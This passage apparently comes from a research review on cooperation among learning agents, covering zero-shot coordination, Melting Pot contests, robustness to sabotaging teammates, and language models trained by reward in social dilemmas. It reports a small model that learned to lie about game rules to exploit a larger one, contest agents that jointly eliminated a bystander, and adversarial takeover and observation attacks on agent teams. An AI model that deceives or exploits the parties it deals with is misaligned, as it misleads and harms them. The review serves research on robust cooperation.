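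The next table compares the joint rewards in three games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that number. Otherwise both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pretrained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
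|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Switching was less useful in CleanUp-lite, where the agents have to coordinate as well as avoid exploitation. The joint reward averaged 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for PPO with the switching agent and 18 for PPO with the agent that always cooperated, but results varied too much between runs to be sure of the order. The switching agent punished its partner mostly by freezing it, which also stopped the partner from cleaning.

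### Larger groups and known identities

Morri and colleagues restricted their method to two players because it is then clear who defected and whom to punish. In a larger group, punishing one defector may also harm cooperators. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a method based on experience and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA and another shaping method in a donation game with ten agents.

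In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied 32 independent Q-learners that played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. When the agents met randomly chosen neighbours on a network, denser connections led to more mutual defection. They suggest that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, which weakens the link between its current behaviour and later rewards, much as a lower discount factor would.

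In a second experiment, agents chose their partners and saw each partner's last one, five or ten moves. Some also saw a number identifying the partner. When agents saw only one past move, adding this number reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they saw five or ten, mutual cooperation stayed above 50%, and the number no longer had a statistically significant effect.

According to Son and colleagues, a defector has to learn to exploit only the partner it picks, while a cooperator attracts many defectors and has to learn to retaliate against each one separately. If agents can't see identities, a cooperator can learn a single response to anyone who has recently defected. Longer records make such general responses more useful, so agents rely less on identities.

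Knowing the partner also undermined cooperation in Weis and colleagues' first ablation, but there it was because agents no longer needed to adapt within a game. In both experiments, agents cooperated more when they had to judge a partner by its behaviour.

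## Tests with unfamiliar, faulty and hostile partners

Two agents that share every reward can't gain by exploiting each other, but they may still fail to work together if they trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten identical levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull a lever, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. One pair that trains together might soon settle on the third lever, and another pair on the seventh. Both pairs then score 1 every time, but if they swap partners, nobody scores.

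*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet, and better incentives wouldn't help, as with the two driving models.

### Private conventions

Hu and colleagues then reduce the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Agents in self-play never choose it, because the other nine pay more. But a stranger can't tell which of the nine an agent has settled on, so a guess among them matches one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one that both players can distinguish from the rest.

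Their training method, other-play, steers agents to this choice by giving each agent its own random labels for the nine equal levers. One agent's "lever 3" may be its partner's "lever 7", so the pair can't build a convention on the labels. The agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, so they earn 0.1 less with a familiar partner but about 0.79 more with a stranger who trained in the same way.

The researchers also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. Because the card colours are interchangeable, other-play shuffles the colours separately for each player. The next table compares four training methods, with twelve agents for each.

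| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict how well the agents will play with unfamiliar ones. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. The prediction task, in which agents learn to judge whether a card is playable, probably helped because it made them base their behaviour on the cards instead of a private code.

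Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. An agent's success with copies of its own design is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with people.

Other-play requires the designer to know which features are interchangeable, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't determine what the agents should coordinate on instead. With ten identical levers, for example, other-play's success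 rate can be no higher than one in ten.

### Melting Pot

Hanabi players win or lose together, but *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extended tests with unfamiliar agents to games in which interests also conflict. Melting Pot has more than 80 test scenarios based on 21 games for two to sixteen players. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the background agents that appear in its test scenarios.

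The designers trained these background agents to behave in particular ways. In Cleanup, for instance, one kind cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. The scenarios vary who is in the majority:

- In **resident** scenarios, the agents under test outnumber the strangers. These scenarios usually test whether cooperation within the group survives a few outsiders.
- In **visitor** scenarios, the strangers outnumber the agents under test, which often have to work out the local conventions and follow them.
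- In **universalization** scenarios, there are no strangers, and every player uses the same policy.

A company's self-driving cars would need to do well in all of these scenarios, because they might be rare in one city and common in another. The universalization scenarios reveal agents that depend on a fixed division of labour. In one game about chemical reactions, a group did well with its usual members but badly when all players were copies of one member. A hunting pair with one chaser and one blocker could fail in the same way if both were blockers.

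The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background agents. Leibo and colleagues rescaled it so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst was often an agent that moved at random, and the best was often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. If the random agent earned 10 and the exploiter 50, an agent that earned 30 would score 0.5.

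The researchers tested three learning algorithms, each with individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, also with rewards shared among all players. The algorithms did about equally well in games of mixed interests. Agents trained on shared rewards scored lower overall than those trained on individual rewards. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two of the algorithms scored about the same in training with either reward, but in the tests their shared-reward versions scored much closer to random. These agents had met only cooperators during training, so defectors could exploit them. Defectors can also exploit cooperative language models.

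This doesn't contradict Peysakhovich and Lerer's result for prosocial agents, which depends on the partner learning. Melting Pot's background agents have finished training.

In Cleanup, however, only agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random. Even exploiters, which had trained with the partners they faced in the test, did poorly because each pursued only its own reward in a game that requires cooperation. In most games, agents with shared rewards also raised the background agents' returns, which the main score doesn't include.

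### The contests

That omission mattered in a 2023 contest, which Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Melting Pot Contest*. Entrants submitted agents for four games: Cleanup, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game about dividing territory. The organisers tested the entries of 23 finalist teams in 51 new scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. They used a different scale, and eight teams scored above 1, which meant beating the best of the agents published with *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022).

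The winning team wrote separate rules for each game by hand, without using learning, and improved them by watching how they performed. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. High-scoring teams, especially those with hand-written policies, often left the background agents with low returns. In one territory scenario, two submitted agents raised their score by working together to eliminate the only background agent and then dividing the land between them.

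Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results. They used labels for what each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention, to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some requirements occurred in only a few scenarios, but they suggest that the ranking measured general skill at the games more than cooperation.

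In 2024, many of the same organisers ran a successor contest for agents built on language models. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 25 teams submitted agents, which averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat a simple comparison agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required an ability such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. All the agents had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's much stronger models can do. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so the agents may again have been fitted to the situations their designers could see.

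Researchers still use Melting Pot to test new methods. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), an agent that predicts its partner's intentions did better than the other methods tested in a two-player mining game with three unfamiliar background agents.

### One bad teammate

Melting Pot's background agents are competent at what they do, but a team may also contain a member that malfunctions or works against the others. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in StarCraft II, a video game of simulated battles. They trained a team of five units on a shared reward until it won almost every battle. They then took control of one unit while the other four kept their learned policies. The results below come from 500 games for each kind of behaviour by the controlled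 unit.

| Behaviour of the controlled unit | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action it rates worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

A team member acting at random, as a broken one might, caused about 84% of the loss in reward that the hostile policy caused. Lin and colleagues didn't test a team of four, so some of the loss may come from having one fewer fighter.

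They also showed that an attacker can harm the team without controlling the unit directly. In another experiment, they altered only one unit's observations, choosing false readings that led it to take harmful actions. The team lost every game and its reward fell to about 9.4, although all five units still used the policies that had previously won almost every battle.

The unit trained to lower the team's reward left its teammates at the start of the battle and hid until they were nearly defeated. It then moved towards the enemy and got itself defeated too. By contrast, a unit that always took the action it rated worst stayed hidden and survived.

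*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found similar weaknesses in StarCraft teams trained with two common algorithms. Teams with a "traitor" lost heavily under both algorithms, although those trained with one of them still won occasionally on one map. Tampering with the rewards was also very effective and made whole teams flee from their opponents.

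### Training with varied partners

An agent that has trained with many kinds of partner has less opportunity to rely on the habits of one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied partners with varied surroundings. They mainly used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and receive a joint reward for each dish they deliver. Their method has two stages:

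1. Several agents each train by self-play in a large number of randomly generated kitchens. The researchers save copies from early, middle and late in training, so the collection includes poor cooks as well as good ones.
2. A new agent trains with these saved partners, which no longer learn, again in many different kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

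The new agent did better than agents from earlier methods when it played with separately trained partners in five standard kitchens, none of which it had seen in training. In tests with 73 people, it also earned more than agents from the five other methods tested, and the people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goals were unfamiliar, agents trained in varied surroundings but only by self-play earned about half as much as the new agent. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goals, so training with varied partners had no obvious drawback.

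The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was a good cook, since it could expect the partner to help fill that pot. With a poor cook, it used its last onion to complete a soup in another pot, so that at least one dish would be made. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal activity to predict, better than chance, how much training the partner had received, and its accuracy improved as the game went on.

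Training with varied partners helps most when an agent is paired with its worst partner. *PopGen* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play or by an older method with multiple partners earned nothing with their worst partners in two games, one of them Overcooked. Training with a more varied set of partners raised this worst-case reward. The average reward also rose, but the gains levelled off beyond four partners.

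But more varied training partners don't always make for better agents. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, produced the most varied set of Overcooked partners in their comparison, and agents trained with it coordinated worse with strangers. They conclude that the diversity of the training partners is a poor guide to how well an agent will do. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their partners scored 0.299 on a measure of how differently agents act in the same situation, while those of one less successful method scored 0.429. The comparison isn't clean, because only Zhang and colleagues' agents also trained in varied kitchens. But an agent may learn little of use from partners that behave in ways no real partner would.

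Practice with weak partners can even help agents work with familiar ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents that trained with a range of poor partners did better with strangers than agents from earlier methods did. In two kitchens, they also did better with their own training partners.

### Training for faults and judging teammates

All these partners were trying to cook. To prepare a team for members that aren't, a designer can simulate failures during training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two learning opponents to the team's training. One decides when a malfunction happens and which agent it affects. The other controls the faulty agent's actions, which may be random or as harmful as possible. Failures therefore happen when they matter, rather than mostly when the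 team could easily cope. The method consistently made teams more robust in four games, including a pursuit game and StarCraft.

Training with faulty teammates can make agents too cautious. Suppose an agent earns 10 by relying on a sound teammate, 0 by relying on a faulty one, and 6 by working alone. If teammates are faulty in a fraction q of training episodes, relying on them earns 10(1 − q) on average, so the agent learns to work alone when q is above 40%. If all its later teammates are sound, it still works alone and earns 6 instead of 10. Similarly, the risk-averse pairs that settled on hare in the grid Stag Hunt missed the larger reward for stag.

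An agent can avoid much of this cost by judging each teammate from its behaviour. Suppose it initially puts the chance that a teammate is hostile at 10%. A hostile teammate fails to help 80% of the time and a sound one fails 10% of the time. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

This probability is above 40%, so the agent should now work alone. After two failures in a row, it is 88%. If the teammate helps after its first failure, the probability drops to about 16%, and the agent should rely on it again. The agent still makes mistakes, because one sound teammate in ten fails the first time, but it no longer has to treat every teammate as a likely saboteur.

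*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) builds this kind of reasoning into training. Each agent has a hidden type, sound or hostile, and the others have to act well without knowing it. The researchers tested the method in a toy game, a foraging game and StarCraft, against an adversary that could take over any agent and had learned to do as much damage as possible. The method did far better than the alternatives and as well as an ideal defence in which agents know each other's true types. When all the agents were sound, they cooperated about as well as agents trained with the standard algorithm.

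Agents that judge teammates by their behaviour have no reason to suspect a hostile one that behaves well until a decisive moment, and by then it may be too late to respond. Training with simulated faults at critical moments may help more in this case, because it teaches the team not to depend on any one member when a failure would do the most harm.

### Selfish and hostile partners

A selfish partner harms others only when it benefits, while a hostile one will accept a loss to harm them, like the StarCraft unit that got itself defeated. Both may look like defectors, but they respond differently to reciprocity.

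In each round of the donation game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates loses 100 points if its partner always defects, whether that partner is selfish or hostile. An agent that plays Tit-for-Tat does much better against both kinds of partner. A selfish partner that learns will find that steady cooperation earns it about 200 points, while steady defection earns it 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. This gives it a strong reason to cooperate, and if it does, the Tit-for-Tat agent also earns about 200. A hostile partner will defect throughout, so the Tit-for-Tat agent loses 1 point in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. Reciprocity limits the loss but doesn't produce cooperation, because the hostile partner is willing to give up the 200 points it could have earned.

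Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a partner gives weight w to its own reward and weight 1 − w to reducing the other agent's. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 a round, so the partner values it at

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

The partner values mutual defection at 0, so Tit-for-Tat can get it to cooperate only if w is above one half, meaning that the partner puts more weight on its own gain than on the other player's loss.

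Forgiveness is also riskier with a hostile partner. When an agent that plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift tries cooperating again, a selfish partner that learns may eventually cooperate too and make up for the agent's losses, but a hostile one exploits each attempt.

In the donation game, the worst a partner can do is refuse to help. A hostile teammate can do more harm, and the others may not be able to punish it without hurting the team. If the other four StarCraft units had stopped fighting in response to the saboteur, they would only have lowered the team's reward further. Fines like those in Hughes and colleagues' experiments deter a selfish agent, but not one that ignores its own reward, and a hostile agent would willingly give up the small amount of reward needed to fine its teammates.

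Removing a hostile agent from the team, or arranging the work so that no single member can ruin it, can work whatever the agent's goals are. But agents can also abuse the power to exclude others. In the Melting Pot territory game, two agents eliminated a stranger and took its land.

An agent could test what kind of partner it has by withdrawing cooperation for a while. A selfish partner that can still adapt should start to cooperate, while a hostile or broken one won't. But this test takes time, and it would be a mistake with a partner that is following a different convention. That partner needs to learn what the agent is doing, and withdrawing cooperation would make that harder.

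## Language models trained by reward in social dilemmas

The agents in the experiments so far began training with no knowledge of their game, and most acted more or less at random at first. A language model already has behavioral tendencies when it plays its first social dilemma. It has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, including a good deal about fairness, promises and revenge. Its developers have then trained it further on examples of good answers and usually on people's preferences between answers.

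Those habits are often cooperative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three early models cooperated at least as much as a typical person in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, and attributes the differences to how each company trains its models.

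In theory, two learners that start out cooperating should keep hunting together in a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, training on individual rewards should gradually eliminate cooperation unless partners punish defection.

### Three games in words

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They wrote three two-player games as text, each lasting ten rounds.

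The simplest game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompts label the actions A and B and never name the game, because the models' training data probably includes it.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see both sets of values. The players simultaneously request some number of each item. If their requests for an item add up to more than ten, it is divided in proportion to the requests. A cooperator leaves each item to whoever values it more and asks for half if the values are equal, while a defector asks for everything. Two cooperators would average 127.5 points each per round, and two defectors 82.5. A defector paired with a cooperator would average 141.7 and leave its partner with 68.3, so this is also a Prisoner's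 Dilemma.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both request coins.

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. If both report their hands honestly, they learn that Alice values the coins more. If Alice then asks for all ten coins and Bob for none, Alice earns 100 and Bob earns nothing. Each has the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50 over many rounds if they keep doing this. If Bob also asks for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to Alice and 5 to Bob. The game then reveals both hands and both requests, so Alice can see that Bob asked for all ten.

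When Bob is greedy, he gains 5 points and Alice loses 50. If Alice retaliates the next time Bob has the winning hand, she gains 5 and he loses 50, which is ten times what he gained from greed, before discounting. Reciprocity should therefore be easy to sustain in this game if training can produce it.

### Training on individual rewards

The researchers used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models by reward. They ran each game several times with the same random hands or item values, then compared the agent's returns:

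advantage = return in this game − average return in the other games of the group

If an agent earned 300, 250, 250 and 200 in four such games, its advantage in the first is 300 minus the average of the other three (about 233), or about 67, and training makes the text it wrote in that game more likely. The actual method calculates the advantage separately for each round, counting only rewards from that round onwards. Each model played against itself, but training scored each player's text only by that player's own return.

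Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of constant defection and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. The trained models asked for the maximum of every item, even items their partner valued more.

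In Trust-and-Split, however, they kept reporting their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. They probably stayed truthful because training gave them no incentive to change their messages, rather than because they still had a scruple about lying. If both players ask for everything regardless of what the other has written, the messages don't affect anyone's reward.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had found much the same with a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, trained with a different method, PPO. Two copies that each learned from their own reward settled on mutual defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated Stag Hunt, 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare. A language model's initial habits therefore don't reliably put it in the basin of attraction of joint hunting, at least when the model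 is this small and can answer only with a single word.

Cooperation can also decline before anyone trains a model on a game. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven publicly released models: after learning from raw text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In a three-player donation game with a record of the last 40 rounds and the most favourable payoffs tested, the average cooperation rate was 54% at the raw-text stage, 16% after training on example answers and 12% after the final stage. Training on example answers accounted for most of the drop, so reward training can't be its main cause.

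It isn't clear that the raw-text models had a cooperative habit to lose in this game, though. They cooperated in 53–54% of rounds at every payoff tested, which is close to chance. Later training may have made the models respond to an incentive that had not affected their choices before. Liu and colleagues found that the later versions generally responded more strongly to costs and benefits. Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in the later versions. Across the six games with two actions, showing 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the raw-text stage, 8 after training on example answers and 11 after the final stage. *CoopEval* (2026) cites other studies in which training models to reason led to more free-riding.

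### Training on the sum of both rewards

Piche and colleagues then changed only the reward in Trust-and-Split, training each agent on a shared reward, the sum of both players' rewards. These agents learned to cooperate almost perfectly with each other, each earning 49.9 out of a possible 50 per round, compared with 27.5 for self-interested agents playing each other.

When the two kinds played each other, the agents trained on summed rewards earned 17.5 and the self-interested ones earned 50.6. The four averages form a payoff table with R = 49.9, S = 17.5, T = 50.6 and P = 27.5, which is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A self-interested agent earns only 0.7 more from a cooperator than it would have earned by cooperating, but the cooperator earns 32.4 less than it would have with another cooperator.

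The cooperators earned less against a greedy partner than they could have. A player that asks for all ten coins whenever it has the winning hand, and for none otherwise, would average 25 against such a partner. If the players left no coins unclaimed, the averages imply that the cooperators got only about a third of the coins when they had the winning hand, although asking for all ten would have got them half. They apparently conceded coins even when they valued them more than their partner did.

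They had no defence because they were trained on the summed reward. An agent trained this way loses nothing when a partner takes coins that the partner values highly, so it has no reason to protect its own share. Its training partners were learning from the same sum and soon stopped asking for coins they valued less, so the agent had little chance to learn how to respond to a partner that keeps asking. Cooperation learned from the summed reward therefore depended on the partner having been trained the same way. The agents trained on shared rewards in Melting Pot were similarly weak against defectors.

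This is a serious problem if the agents have different owners. A self-interested agent earns more than a cooperator against any mix of the two kinds, by 0.7 when it meets cooperators and by 10 when it meets other self-interested agents. An owner would train on summed rewards only with some assurance about everyone else's agents.

### A collective reward in larger groups

*Avalon-M1* offers evidence from a larger and newer model, with 120 billion parameters. Its developers trained the model to work in teams on tasks such as programming and research, with one collective reward. On those tasks, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The developers also tested saved versions of the model, in groups of eight, on games it had not trained on.

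One was a Stag Hunt in which at least six of the eight players had to choose stag for it to pay off, while hare guaranteed 4 tokens. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. If each of the other seven players independently chooses stag with probability 0.56, the chance that at least five of them do is about 34%, so stag would have to pay about 12 tokens to be worth the risk. At 98%, success is almost certain. Choosing hare was therefore reasonable for later versions of the model, given how cautious the other players had become, and that caution was self-fulfilling. Their written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often than before, but not self-interest.

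In a public goods game, each player can put tokens into a pot that benefits everyone. At step 50 of training, players contributed about half of their tokens on average. Contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to just over half by the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. The collective reward evidently did not give the model a general disposition to cooperate.

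This was a single training run, and the developers didn't train the same model on individual tasks for comparison. The changes may have come from reward training in general rather than from the collective reward.

### How Advantage Alignment works

An agent needs to cooperate with partners that cooperate and stop when they don't. LOLA can teach this to small networks, but its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a model with billions of them. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which changes only the number that training assigns to each action. For agent 1 in round t, that number is

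A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in round t, and ordinary training uses it alone. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the partner did better than usual from then on. The sum in square brackets measures how well the agent did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more, and β sets the strength of the whole added term.

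The addition is positive when the record and the partner's advantage have the same sign. Training therefore strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly.

Suppose the agent's advantage was −1 in the last round because its partner was greedy, and there were no earlier rounds. With γ = 0.9, the record is −0.9. The agent now retaliates, which hurts it a little (A₁ = −0.5) and its partner more (A₂ = −2). With β = 1, the addition is 0.9 × (−2) × (−0.9) = 1.62, for a total of 1.12. Ordinary training would discourage the retaliation, but this method encourages it. If the last round had gone well, with an advantage of 1, the same action would have scored −2.12.

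The formula comes from assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the higher the return it expects from it. An agent can then make good treatment more likely by ensuring that its partner gets a higher return from treating it well than from treating it badly. Unlike a summed reward, this doesn't require the agent to value its partner's gains for their own sake.

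If β, the strength of the addition, is too small, the agents become greedy as before, but if it is too large, the addition can outweigh the agent's own reward. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, agents can then raise their score by doing badly themselves. The researchers used the smallest value that reliably avoided greed in each game, which was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

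In half the games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself, saved during training, instead of its current self.

### Results with different partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator. They lost the first round against a constant defector and then defected. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 each when playing each other, about 86% of the maximum. They earned 82.0 against defectors, almost as much as the 82.5 that defectors earn with each other and well above the unconditional cooperator's 68.3.

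The next table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for each kind of agent and partner, over eight training runs of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Agent's training | Partner trained on summed rewards | Partner trained on its own reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
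| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, but they cooperated less fully with each other than agents trained on summed rewards did. When paired with agents trained on summed rewards, they exploited them somewhat, earning 44.9 while their partners earned 37.1. They were reciprocal towards partners that punished greed, but somewhat greedy towards others.

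The table also shows what owners might choose. Take an owner deciding between Advantage Alignment and training on its own reward, when other owners face the same choice. The payoffs are now R = 41.6, S = 26.2, T = 30.0 and P = 27.5, which is a Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula gives a threshold of

p* = 1.3 / (11.6 + 1.3) ≈ 10%

An owner does better with Advantage Alignment if more than about one in ten partners also use it. With summed rewards, the owner did not do better, no matter how many partners also used them. This is the strongest argument for Advantage Alignment, although the estimate comes from one game and one model.

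Prompting was a poor substitute for training. An untrained model that was told to play tit-for-tat, and how to do it, mostly did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other games.

### Opponents trained to exploit

All those partners had finished learning. In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one player and trained a Qwen model to earn as much as possible against that player in Trust-and-Split.

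The frozen player was first GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit it, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. One trick was to misstate the rules. When the small model had scissors and the large model had rock, the small model would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. The large model accepted this, and in the conversation that the researchers examined, it used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the claim. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, accepted the same kind of lie in a single run.

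The agents that had learned greed in self-play reported their hands honestly, whereas this agent learned to lie. An agent can gain reward by lying when its partner acts on what it is told. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a related result, in which agents learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

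When the frozen player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the newcomer could not exploit it and learned to cooperate because that earned the most. The researchers repeated this with eight training runs. The test shows that a large model can lose to a much smaller one trained specifically against it. It doesn't show that today's strongest models would be exploited in the same way, because both exploited models date from 2025 and had little time to reason.

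Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that a partner that is still learning can be just as vulnerable. As in the earlier experiments with small networks, one agent learned from its reward over a series of games, while its partner updated after every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slower learner ended up earning 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10, less than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, the same method led both players to hunt stag, and each earned 3.96. An agent that can influence its partner's learning will do so in whatever way increases its own reward.

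### How reliable the method is

In two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, the agents turned greedy. If those two runs averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the 41.6 in the table combines quite good cooperation with complete failure. The failed runs also had a technical fault in which the probabilities used to generate text no longer matched those used in training, and the model's answers began to break the required format. Better software might prevent some of these failures.

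The method also failed to transfer to another family of models. With the same prompts and settings, all three runs of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. This shows that the method is fragile, but it may still work on other models, since the researchers did not adjust the settings for Olmo 3.

Training also requires the partner's advantages, which are calculated from its rewards. A rival company would be unlikely to share its agent's rewards, but an owner can train an agent against copies of that agent, whose rewards the owner knows. Once trained, the agent needs only what it sees in the game. The requirement becomes an obstacle if the agent has to keep learning after release, or if its partners have different goals from the copies it trained with.

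### Choosing training partners

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using three runs for each version.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping of games by random values | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

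Training an agent against earlier versions of itself made a large difference in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without them became greedy. But this was not enough to produce cooperation. Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy even though the agent still played earlier versions of itself half the time.

This seems to conflict with Weis and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate from individual rewards when they played half their games against random fixed strategies. The choice of partners may explain the difference. Earlier versions of one agent are similar to each other, and if none of them reliably punishes greed, the agent gains nothing by adapting to them. Random strategies vary much more, which gives an agent a reason to find out what kind of partner it has. Weis and colleagues' games were also ten times as long, which leaves more time to test a partner,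 and their networks had not been trained on human language. Training language models against random strategies in Piche and colleagues' games would help show which of these differences matter.

Experiments in a simulated market support the idea that the partner's behaviour matters. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to set prices against one rival. Cooperation here means keeping prices high. The researchers used GRPO with individual rewards and varied only the rival:

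- Against a copy of itself, the model learned to add a fixed margin to its costs, close to the competitive level, and ignored the rival's price.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at about the level a monopolist would choose. It never learned to punish, because that rival never undercut it first.
- Against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, it learned in some runs to match the cuts.

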